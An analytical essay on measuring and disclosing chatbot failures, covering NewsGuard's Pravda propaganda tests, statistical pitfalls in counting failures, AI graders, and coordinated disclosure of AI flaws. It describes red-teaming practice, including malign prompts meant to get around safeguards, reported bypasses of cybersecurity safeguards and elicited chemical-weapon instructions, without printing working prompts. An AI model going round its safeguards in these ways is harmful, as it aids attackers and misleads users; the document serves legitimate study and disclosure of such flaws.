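A much-quoted test of Russian propaganda in chatbots went through all of these stages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) is about Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard had found 207 provably false claims on the network. It took a "sampling" of 15, without explaining how it chose them, and wrote three prompts about each. Its analysts put the 45 prompts to ten chatbots and judged that 33.55% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim.

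NewsGuard published the total and some of the worst answers, but no results for individual chatbots, because it considered the problem systemic. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) covered the findings the same day. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The AI-written summary in its *Russian Propaganda Infiltrates Major AI Chatbots* (2025) described the result as "33% of chatbot outputs", which implies a share of everything chatbots write, although the figure was a share of 450 answers about known falsehoods.

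NewsGuard had encouraged that reading by writing that 3.6 million propaganda articles were now part of what Western AI systems produce. The network published roughly that many articles in 2024, but the chatbots in the test cited only 92 of its articles.

### Counting the tries nobody sees

A product that fails on 1% of tries has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent tries, even if the tries are spread among testers who don't know of each other. Suppose twenty newsrooms each try this product 20 times. Each has an 18% chance of seeing a failure, so three or four will probably see one and publish it, while the rest have nothing to report. Readers then see several newsrooms confirm the same problem but never learn that there were 400 tries in total, even though no newsroom hid anything.

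The significance of one published failure depends on the total number of attempts (the denominator). The table gives the failure rates consistent with one failure at the usual 95% level, if the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance.

| Tries behind one published failure | Failure rates consistent with it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 300 | 0.01% to 1.8% |

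A tester can also overstate the failure rate by dropping prompts that didn't fail. Suppose someone drafts 100 prompts that each fail 10% of the time, tries each one once and keeps the ten or so that failed. A report on those prompts would show ten failures out of ten, but only about one would fail if the tester ran them again. A second run therefore separates prompts that failed by chance from those that fail often. By that standard, the 36 prompts that kept failing in CCDH's API test of ChatGPT did not just fail by chance.

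### When a tester finds no failures

A clean result also needs a denominator. To find the highest failure rate that it leaves open, a tester can ask which rate *p* would produce no failures in *n* tries only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. So a rate of about 1% is still possible after 300 clean tries, and a rate of about 10% is still possible after 30.

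NewsGuard's *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested Amazon's voice assistant Alexa+ and the voice versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 20 false claims, with three prompts for each claim. Alexa+ repeated none of the claims in 60 answers. By the 3/*n* rule, it could still repeat such claims up to 5% of the time. The true limit is probably higher, because a product that rejects a claim in one wording will often reject it in the other two. If it always did, the 60 answers would count as only 20 separate tries, and the limit would be about 14%.

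### Two tests that seem to contradict each other

Seven months after NewsGuard's report, the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published a far more reassuring result. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that Russia is "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with false claims for them to absorb. It found that chatbots supported Kremlin-linked falsehoods in 5% of answers.

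| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Published March 6, 2025 | Tested April 22, 2025; published October 15 |
| Products | Ten chatbots, including the four in the other study | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, through their websites |
| Subject matter | 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | 13 questions: five on claims from NewsGuard's report, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure claims from Pravda stories |
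| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral, with a request for a yes or no, an explanation and sources |
| Repetition | One answer per prompt from each chatbot | Eight answers per question from each chatbot, four in Manchester and four in Bern |
| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 151 of 450 (33.6%) | 21 of 416 (5.0%) |
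| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The failure rates differ almost sevenfold, but the shares of answers with Pravda links are fairly close. The comparison of links is rough, because two of NewsGuard's chatbots never cite sources and the academics explicitly asked for sources. Still, the results suggest that the two tests differed less in what the chatbots found online than in what the testers asked them to do with it.

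NewsGuard wrote three prompts for each claim. The innocent prompt asked whether the claim was true, the leading prompt assumed it was, and the malign prompt was meant to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions. Both tested the claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned it, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. A chatbot has to reject the premise of NewsGuard's question to answer correctly, but it can answer the other question with "no".

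NewsGuard later gave the German broadcaster DW a figure that shows how much the malign prompts mattered. According to Walter and Muros (2025), in *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?*, the testers received a wrong answer to a neutral or leading prompt "in around 16% of all cases". The figure has two possible meanings:

- If it means 16% of the 300 neutral and leading prompts, those prompts produced 48 false answers. The malign prompts produced the other 103, a failure rate of 69%.
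- If it means 16% of all 450 answers, the neutral and leading prompts produced 72 false answers, a failure rate of 24%. The malign prompts then failed 53% of the time.

Dropping the malign prompts would therefore lower NewsGuard's result from 33.6% to 16% or 24%. That drop would account for about a third to three-fifths of the gap between the two tests.

NewsGuard used leading prompts and counted caveated answers as false, which probably explains much of the rest. The academics included widely debunked claims, but this matters little, because even if all 21 false answers came from the other ten questions, the failure rate on those would be only 6.6%.

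The choice of products probably doesn't explain much either. The Decoder reports NewsGuard's rates for August 2025, which NewsGuard did publish by product. ChatGPT repeated false claims in 40% of cases, Copilot in 37% and Gemini in 17%, compared with 35% across all ten chatbots. Gemini was among the best in that test but produced 14 of the 21 false answers in the academic study, so a ranking from one set of prompts may not hold for another.

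Later tests support the explanation based on wording. In the voice test, ChatGPT and Gemini repeated false claims in 19 of 40 answers to malign prompts (48%) and in eight of the 80 other answers (10%). Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. The study was for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions and 24% for malicious ones. Citing a Russian source is different from repeating a falsehood, but both were more common when the prompts were malicious.

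### NewsGuard's answer to its critics

Alyukov and colleagues complained that NewsGuard had not published its full prompts or coding scheme, had used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and had confused claims that the chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation. The complaint about unpublished prompts is fair, but the others are partly overstated. NewsGuard's report defined its three scoring categories, and its rules counted an answer as a debunk if it classified a claim as misinformation. Only the third of its prompts classed as malign aimed to produce falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues also deliberately included obscure claims in their own list.

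NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers such criticism in general terms, without naming the study. It says that the company's leading and malign prompts are "a feature, not a bug", because some people come to chatbots with an agenda and propagandists use chatbots to produce false stories. It adds that a test repeated weeks later will probably give different results, since fact-checks appear and companies update their models. NewsGuard also offers prompts to researchers on request.

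The defense of malign prompts is a good argument for running them and a poor one for averaging them with the rest. A company that wants to stop propagandists needs the failure rate on malign prompts, and a reader who wants to know what an ordinary question will bring up needs the rate on neutral ones. The 33.6% is right for neither of them. It would describe people who ask about these claims only if a third of them wanted to produce propaganda. On the first reading of the DW figure, if 1% of them did, the overall rate would be

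0.01 × 69% + 0.99 × 16% = 16.5%

and even that assumes that the others ask leading questions as often as neutral ones.

NewsGuard's point about timing has some merit. The academics tested the chatbots 47 days after NewsGuard's report, which had put corrections of these claims online. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that in an informal check of a few prompts in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed the Truth Social claim and another of NewsGuard's claims as false and linked to fact-checkers. A later test may therefore partly measure the effect of the earlier one's publicity. However, NewsGuard says that it tests claims in the month when they are spreading, and the claims in this test dated from April 2022 to February 2025, so the older ones had already had years to attract corrections.

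The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, wrote that chatbots tend to be reliable on events that many outlets have covered and to fail where little credible information exists. Alyukov and colleagues likewise found Pravda links only in answers to narrow questions. The two sides still disagree about whether Russia is deliberately exploiting those gaps, which neither test was designed to settle. NewsGuard also sells AI companies a data service for blocking false claims. That is a reason to look closely at how it picks its prompts, though it doesn't make the answers it recorded any less real.

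### Why 416 answers can count as 58

Most margins of error assume that each answer is independent of the others. But answers to the same question resemble each other, so a second one adds less information than an answer to a new question. If *n* answers come in groups of *m*, and the correlation within a group is *ρ*, they carry about as much information as this number of independent answers:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

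A correlation of 0 means that answers in the same group are no more alike than any others, and a correlation of 1 means that they always have the same outcome. The test of ten chatbots by CCDH and CNN collected 72 answers from each chatbot, four for each scenario. If the correlation was 0.5, those 72 answers gave only as much information as 72 / 2.5, or about 29, independent answers. The margin of error on Claude's refusal rate of 68% would then grow from about 11 percentage points to about 17.

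Real correlations can be much higher. Alyukov and colleagues asked each chatbot each question eight times, which makes 52 pairs of chatbot and question. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from five of those pairs. In three of the five, Copilot linked to Pravda all eight times. The published counts imply a correlation of about 0.87 between repeated answers from the same pair, so for this measure the 416 answers gave about as much information as 58 independent ones. If the false answers were clustered as tightly, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, rather than the 5% observed, which is still far below NewsGuard's result.

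Testers who want a more precise result need more topics, because extra answers on the same topics soon add little. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in a January 2026 test of ten claims. With NewsGuard's usual three prompts per claim, that makes 330 answers, 33 for each claim. A modest correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same claim would make them equivalent to 45 independent answers and widen the margin of error from 5 percentage points to 13. With only ten claims and that correlation, adding chatbots or repeating prompts could never raise that number above 50.

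### How the definition of a failure changes the result

The failure rate also depends on which answers count as failures. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* gives the counts for the 570 answers in NewsGuard's June 2024 audit: 152 repeated a false claim outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 144 were refusals and 245 were debunks. The failure rate is 27% if only outright repetition counts, 32% if repetition with a disclaimer also counts, and 57% if refusals count too. NewsGuard used the middle definition. Its February 2026 voice test defined a false answer as one that repeats the claim "authoritatively", with no mention of caveats. If its analysts applied this new definition, its newer rates are not comparable with the older ones.

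The definition of failure can reverse a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Meanwhile, the share of non-answers fell from 31% to zero. If non-answers also count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, and correct debunks rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots therefore became more useful to people who rely on them to correct rumors, but worse for people who mainly fear confident falsehoods.

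The choice of months also affected the measured increase. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts the rate of false answers at 20%, so a comparison ending in July instead of August would have shown hardly any increase. NewsGuard tests claims circulating at the time, so some of the jump between July and August may reflect harder claims rather than worse chatbots.

The failure rate reported in medical tests also depends on which answers count as failures. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an audit in *BMJ Open* that rated 49.6% of health answers "problematic". Coders put 30% of all answers in a milder category and 19.6% in a severe one, so it would be fair to report either that about half the answers were flawed or that about a fifth were seriously flawed.

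A good scoring rule breaks a judgment into questions that two people are likely to answer the same way. In NPR's experiment with NewsGuard, coders asked whether the start of the answer was right, whether the body examined the claim or its source accurately, and whether the conclusion was correct. They labeled the answer a debunk if all three were yes, a complete failure if all three were no, and "muddled" otherwise. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, but when it compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only failures to challenge a claim at all.

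Google objected that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links. An answer from Meta AI shows why such cases are hard to judge. When asked about a false story that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France, it attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. This might have warned a careful reader, but many people would have stopped reading before then.

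### Human coders and AI graders

People scored the answers in both Russian propaganda tests, and neither publication reports how often two coders agreed. When failures are rare, simple agreement can be high even if coders often disagree about which answers are false. If two coders each label 50 of 1,000 answers false and agree on 95% of all answers, they picked 25 of the same answers, and each picked another 25 that the other considered fine. They agree on only a third of the 75 answers that either called false.

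Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Two coders who each labeled 5% of the answers false at random would agree 90.5% of the time. The coders in the example agreed 95% of the time, so their kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When agreement is this low, a reported failure rate of 5% depends heavily on who did the coding.

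When there are thousands of answers to grade, testers often give the scoring rule to another language model and have it do the grading. An AI grader is cheap and unaffected by fatigue, but it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and it may share the tested chatbot's errors and mark false answers as correct. The same grader can also measure the failure rate accurately for a bad product but not for a good one. Suppose it catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the true failure rate is 33%, the measured rate will also be about 33%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. If the true rate is 5%, the measured rate will be more than 9%, almost double the true figure.

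Testers can correct for this if they know how often the grader errs:

*true rate* = (*reported rate* − *false alarm rate*) / (*catch rate* − *false alarm rate*)

In the example, that is (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 5%. To learn the two error rates, people have to score a random sample of the same answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample must include answers the grader passed, or nobody will find the failures the grader missed.

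### What incident databases can show

Incident databases collect cases from many sources, but a count of their incidents does not show how many bad answers were found. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts submissions from anyone, files NewsGuard's Pravda report under a single incident with 26 other reports. The 151 false answers that NewsGuard got from ten chatbots therefore count as one incident, as could a screenshot of one bad answer.

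The number of recorded incidents depends on several things at once:

*recorded incidents* = *uses* × *failure rate* × *chance that someone notices and reports it*

If use doubles and people become 50% more likely to report a failure, the count of reported failures triples even though the product is just as safe. The count could also fall while a product gets worse, if journalists lose interest in a familiar kind of failure. An incident database records little from a test that finds few failures, so it leans toward alarming results.

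Entries can also record a test as if it were an event in ordinary life. OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) logs NewsGuard's August 2025 test as harm to communities, although the false answers went to NewsGuard's analysts, who already knew the claims were false. The entry's AI-written summary also gives the rate of false information as "up to 40% of the time", but one of the ten chatbots gave false information in 57% of cases.

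Databases are much better at showing what kinds of failure happen than how often they happen. One well-documented entry can alert a company to a problem it had not thought to test for, and a group of similar entries about different products suggests a common cause. Researchers can measure a failure rate by turning those cases into prompts and running them on many products, provided they write new prompts rather than reuse the ones that made the news.

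### What a report should publish

Readers can correct for much of this selection if the testers publish the right counts. The most useful count is the denominator, broken down by topic, wording and product. If NewsGuard had reported its false answers separately for neutral, leading and malign prompts, readers would not have to guess what the 16% meant. The testers should also state how many topics they considered, how they chose among them and how many prompts they dropped after a trial run.

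The denominator of the failure rate should include conversations the testers abandoned and products they tried but left out. Instead of printing every transcript, they could publish a table with one row per attempt, giving the date, prompt label, product and score. Readers could then recalculate the failure rate and see how much the answers cluster.

Alyukov and colleagues published all 13 of their questions and deposited the materials needed to repeat the study. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue printed its 15 English questions. Testers sometimes have good reason to withhold prompts, because some would help people do harm and others stop being useful as tests once the company has seen them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, for example, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. In such cases, testers can publish a random sample of the prompts and deposit the full list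 with a university or another newsroom, where reviewers can inspect it under agreed conditions. NewsGuard offers prompts on request, but this is less useful because it describes them as "fresher", and new prompts can't confirm an old percentage.

The scoring rules should come with borderline examples, the rate of agreement between coders, and separate counts for mild failures, caveated answers and refusals. Readers can then adjust the failure count if they think a warning in the sixth paragraph is good enough, or that refusing to correct a lie is a failure.

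## Whether to tell the company first, and what gets failures fixed

Testers with a sound, fully documented case can publish at once, or tell the company first and wait for a fix. Others show the company a draft before publication. This lets the company point out mistakes in it, as OpenAI did with the assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, but may not leave enough time to fix anything.

### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

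Security researchers usually settle the question through coordinated disclosure:

1. The researcher documents a hole in some software and works out how to reproduce it.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the maker and agrees to stay silent for a limited time.
3. The maker reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
4. The maker writes a patch and releases it.
5. The researcher publishes the finding, so that users know why they need the patch.

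Researchers who reported a flaw to a product's maker traditionally kept it secret for a few months, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They can publish after that even if the maker has done nothing, which gives the maker a reason to act quickly. When several companies' products share a flaw, a coordinator can alert all the companies, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988.

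### Where AI failures differ

An AI failure often can't be fixed with a single patch. Retraining or a new filter may make a harmful answer rarer without ending it, so it is unclear how long a researcher who has told the company should wait before publishing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that users often cannot see which version they have, and that the failure may be impossible to reproduce after a repair. The same flaw also tends to appear in many companies' products, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

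Many of the harms are not security holes, and Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, handles the two separately in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026). It generally tells the developer about a security hole first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer. It applies the same rule to the most serious safeguard failures, such as those that let users get help with biological weapons. For "behavioral flaws", which include flattery, bad mental health advice and the sexual grooming of minors, it decides case by case, based on whether a specific fix exists, whether the company is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect or harm the public.

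Sometimes the two sides disagree over whether the behavior is a flaw. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, days after its launch, over an alleged way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who says the company did not pay her. Willison (2026) quotes her conclusion, from The Atlantic, that the behavior was "the model working as intended" for defenders.

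Some companies rule out certain AI problems before anyone reports them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Seven companies excluded some AI problems because they considered the behavior normal for a model, and eight because they saw too little demonstrable impact.

### The flaw report proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and 32 colleagues, 2025) tries to adapt the security system for reporting flaws so that it covers any flaw in a general-purpose AI system. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee) had proposed this earlier. In a 2025 talk about *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre said that people who find a flaw now tend to keep quiet, email one company, or post it on social media before someone else does.

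Their remedy begins with a standard flaw report. According to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary by two co-authors, Longpre and Appel, the report identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy that the flaw violates, and carries tags that help the company set priorities. If the flaw is in the model's answers, the tester should also state how often relevant prompts produce it. To do that, the tester has to count the relevant prompts tried, which goes beyond showing that the flaw exists.

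Naming the violated policy in a report should shorten some arguments over what counts as a flaw. It would have helped less with Meta's chatbots, because Meta's written rules allowed them to talk romantically with children. The later FLARE-AI paper defines a flaw as a breach of an "explicit or implicit policy", so a tester could report such a case, but the company could still dispute it.

The proposal would also have companies publish rules of engagement that define acceptable testing, and promise not to sue researchers who follow them. Each company would run a disclosure program that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Testers could report anonymously and still stay in touch while the company reproduced and fixed the flaw, which an ordinary email address does not allow.

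One proposal for flaws that several products share is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to the affected developers, data suppliers, model hosts, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. It would also set the waiting period for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains that recipients could subscribe by tag. For example, Meta might ask for every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and an agency for every report about cybersecurity. However, anyone who broke into the center would find a collection of unfixed flaws.

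### What exists in late 2026

No such center yet serves the whole industry. The nearest thing is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that several of the same researchers released in July 2026. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and turns the answers into one report that software can read and route to many recipients. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe it as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organizations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* mentions federal plans for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which probably wouldn't cover a chatbot's advice on dieting.

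Existing channels for reporting failures vary widely. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for FLARE-AI and found that three allowed anonymous reports and eight coordinated with other organizations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Among the companies Piao and colleagues studied, 36% had no reporting channel. Of the policies that mentioned harmful or insecure output, 10 accepted reports about it and 12 excluded them. Of those that mentioned made-up facts, one accepted reports and six excluded them. All nine that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports.

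The largest developers divide reports in much the same way. The table draws on program pages from OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic, on SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and on Barton-Cooper and Gleave for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

| Company | What its open programs accept | What happens to other complaints about answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked AI agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | Considers direct paths to user harm case by case; excludes general breaches of content rules |
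| Anthropic | Security holes; ways around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Asks for an email |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or steal a model | Points to the feedback buttons in each product |
| SpaceXAI | Security holes | Asks for an email |

OpenAI and Anthropic also run programs on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for accepted researchers. OpenAI has doubled its top reward for defeating its biological safeguards to $50,000. In November 2026 it raised the top payout in its bug bounty program to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

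A campaign group that finds a chatbot coaching a child through a fast would have trouble reporting it through any of these programs. OpenAI comes closest to accepting the report, but it wants "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which an outsider who cannot see the system may be unable to name. It also requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time. If OpenAI applied that threshold to harmful advice, the 36 prompts that kept failing in CCDH's API test would qualify, but a failure in one conversation in a hundred would not, even though it could reach far more people.

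The severity scale that Anthropic drafted in 2026 has a similar gap, since it doesn't measure advice that harms the person who asked for it. It rates ways around the cybersecurity safeguards from 0 to 4, based on how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how little effort they take and how easy they are to find.

Companies have reasons to be selective. Google argues that fixing problems with content takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that a reward program is the wrong format for it. Technology companies also complain of a flood of poorly researched bug reports written by AI (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). But these are better reasons to demand good evidence than to offer a thumbs-down button. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's button, they got no acknowledgement and no way to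 track their report.

### The case for publishing at once

A company may ignore a private report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the address xAI gives for such problems, describing a way around the model's safeguards in general and including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automatic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because a victim's lawyers can later use a company's own record of a risk.

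A company may also require testers to keep their findings secret. Anthropic's invitation-only program forbids participants to reveal even resolved problems without its consent, and OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" with a non-disclosure agreement. These terms are much stricter than a delay of a few months, and may stop a researcher from warning a second company with the same flaw. But they apply only to people who sign them, and Anthropic's newer cybersecurity program doesn't require such an agreement. Testers in that program can publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company.

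The best argument for publishing quickly is that users need the warning. A parent who reads that a chatbot gives children diet plans can delete it from their child's phone that evening. If such a failure reached 1,000 more teenagers each week, waiting 60 days to publish would let it reach about 8,600 before their parents were warned.

### The case for waiting

Publication can also teach people how to cause the failure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to get around chatbots' safeguards, and they consider a powerful technique unsafe to post before the company has blocked it. A teenager with an eating disorder could also copy a published prompt. Testers can avoid much of this danger by publishing the result and sending the prompt's exact wording only to the company.

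The company may then repair only the examples it has seen, as Microsoft may have done with the searches NPR reported. Reporting privately before publishing does not prevent this, because the company can make an equally narrow repair after a private report. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some prompts, even from the developer, so it can check whether a fix works on wording the developer has not seen.

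Whether to tell the company first should depend mainly on who gains from knowing about the flaw. If it helps attackers harm other people, early publication mostly helps the attackers, so the tester should wait. If the chatbot harms its own users, they or their parents can act on a warning, and the tester seldom has a good reason to withhold it for two months.

### What happened to the companies an audit named

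The best-known evidence on publicity comes from the Gender Shades audit, which in 2017 tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three did worst or nearly worst on darker-skinned women. The auditors sent the companies the results on December 19 without naming any company, and the findings became public with the names included on February 9, 2018.

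*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups. The later overall error rates for the three named companies are the earlier rates minus the reported improvements.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, 2017 → 2018 | Gap, 2017 → 2018 |
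|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% → 0.5% | 20.8 → 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% → 1.6% | 33.7 → 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% → 4.4% | 34.4 → 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown → 6.6% | Unknown → 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown → 8.7% | Unknown → 31.4 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the named companies. Amazon still misjudged 31.4% of these women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

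This is good evidence that the named companies improved, but weaker evidence that naming them was the cause. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. They were also not a neutral comparison, because Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon after its sales to police became known and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Buolamwini had co-written that audit, so she was measuring the effect of her own work.

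The companies got both private notice and publicity, so the case does not show that publicity works better either. All three released their updates after the 52 days of private notice had ended, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. If those days are counted from the private notice, IBM released its new version only two weeks after the story broke, which suggests that it had begun work before then.

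The repairs may also have been narrow. The auditors had not given the companies their photographs, but they had described the set well enough for someone to rebuild it. A later US government study tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

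### Retesting chatbots

Retests of chatbots after a critical report give mixed results. The BBC found fewer flawed answers the second time, CCDH counted more harmful answers, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found both improvements and declines. These retests had no comparison group of the kind Amazon and Kairos provided, and AI companies change their models so often that any of these shifts could have happened without the publicity.

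A better retest would include products that the first report left out, and calculate

*effect of naming* = (*named after* − *named before*) − (*unnamed after* − *unnamed before*)

Suppose the failure rate falls from 50% to 30% at the named companies and from 48% to 40% at the others. The estimated effect of naming is then a drop of 12 percentage points, which is the 20-point drop at the named companies minus the 8-point drop at the others. This works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by about the same amount, so the testers should choose similar products and test all of them in the first round.

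The testers should also keep half of their prompts secret. If failures fall from 50% to 10% on the published half but only to 45% on the secret half, the company has mostly fixed the published examples rather than the underlying problem. Both halves must include prompts that did not fail the first time, because a retest of only the failed prompts would show fewer failures by chance even if the company had changed nothing.

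### What an engineer, a parent and a regulator need

A finding can be accurate and still be useless to the person who receives it, because people need different details to act on it.

| Reader | What they want to know | Details that help |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Can I make it happen again? | Model and version, app or API, country, settings, time, full conversation, number of failures and attempts |
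| Parent | Could this happen to my child, and what can I do today? | Product and type of account, how much persistence it took, whether any setting prevented it, whether the company has fixed it |
| Regulator | Did the company break a rule or a promise, and did it know? | The rule or promise, how the testers chose their cases, original records, the date the company heard and what it did |

Failure reports often lack details that engineers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version, access route and location, but most of the forms in the survey asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. The number of attempts matters as much, because an engineer who tries to reproduce a rare failure only a few times will probably see nothing and may close the report. An engineer who knows that the failure occurs 2% of the time can work out that it takes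 about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

A news story can leave out the test prompts because families don't need them. A dated message to the company is valuable to a regulator because it shows when the company learned of the problem, so testers have reason to send one even if they publish the same day.

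## What testers may do to get a finding

Testers found many of the failures in these tests by entering a false birthdate, inventing a crisis or pretending to plan an attack. Such lies do little harm if only software receives them, but they can also reach people who never agreed to take part.

### Lying in journalism and in research

Journalists' codes treat deception as a last resort. IPSO (2026), which regulates much of the British press, enforces a code that generally lets reporters misrepresent themselves only in the public interest, and only if they can't get the material any other way. The same rule applies if they hire someone else to do it. Editors must also explain how they decided, at the time, that the deception was proportionate. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics* similarly reserves undercover methods for information "vital to the public".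 An older version, reproduced by The Journalist's Resource, also told reporters to explain such methods in the story.

In GIJN's *Is It Ever OK for Journalists to Lie to Get a Story?*, the Australian scholars Andrea Carson and Denis Muller set out six questions for reporters, including whether they had reasonable grounds to suspect the target. Carson and Muller approve of the undercover operation against Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to influence elections, but not of Al Jazeera's infiltration of the National Rifle Association.

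Most chatbot tests do well by these standards. A reporter who announces a test learns only how the company treats announced tests. Reporters usually disclose in the headline that they posed as a teenager, so readers know about the deception. Testers often have no prior reason to suspect the product, but that matters less than it would with a person, just as nobody needs to suspect a defect before crash-testing a car that is on sale.

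University researchers answer to ethics boards, which mainly protect human subjects. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person whom a researcher studies through interaction or identifiable private information. In paired tests, landlords and car dealers spent time on customers who would never rent or buy. A study that records only a chatbot's answers, by contrast, usually has no human subjects, so a board may have nothing to review. Nobody then has to ask what happens to the person typing the prompts, or to a stranger who receives an email from an AI agent. Newsrooms and campaign groups seldom have such a board, but they can write down their answers to the same questions before they start.

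### Whether software can be deceived

When a tester poses as a troubled teenager, the lie to the chatbot doesn't humiliate anyone or betray a confidence. It is also an ordinary lie. In 2025, according to PBS, anyone could open a ChatGPT account by entering a birthdate that made them at least 13. Posing as a teenager also avoids involving real ones, since the obvious alternatives are to ask a troubled teenager to run the test or to read one's chats.

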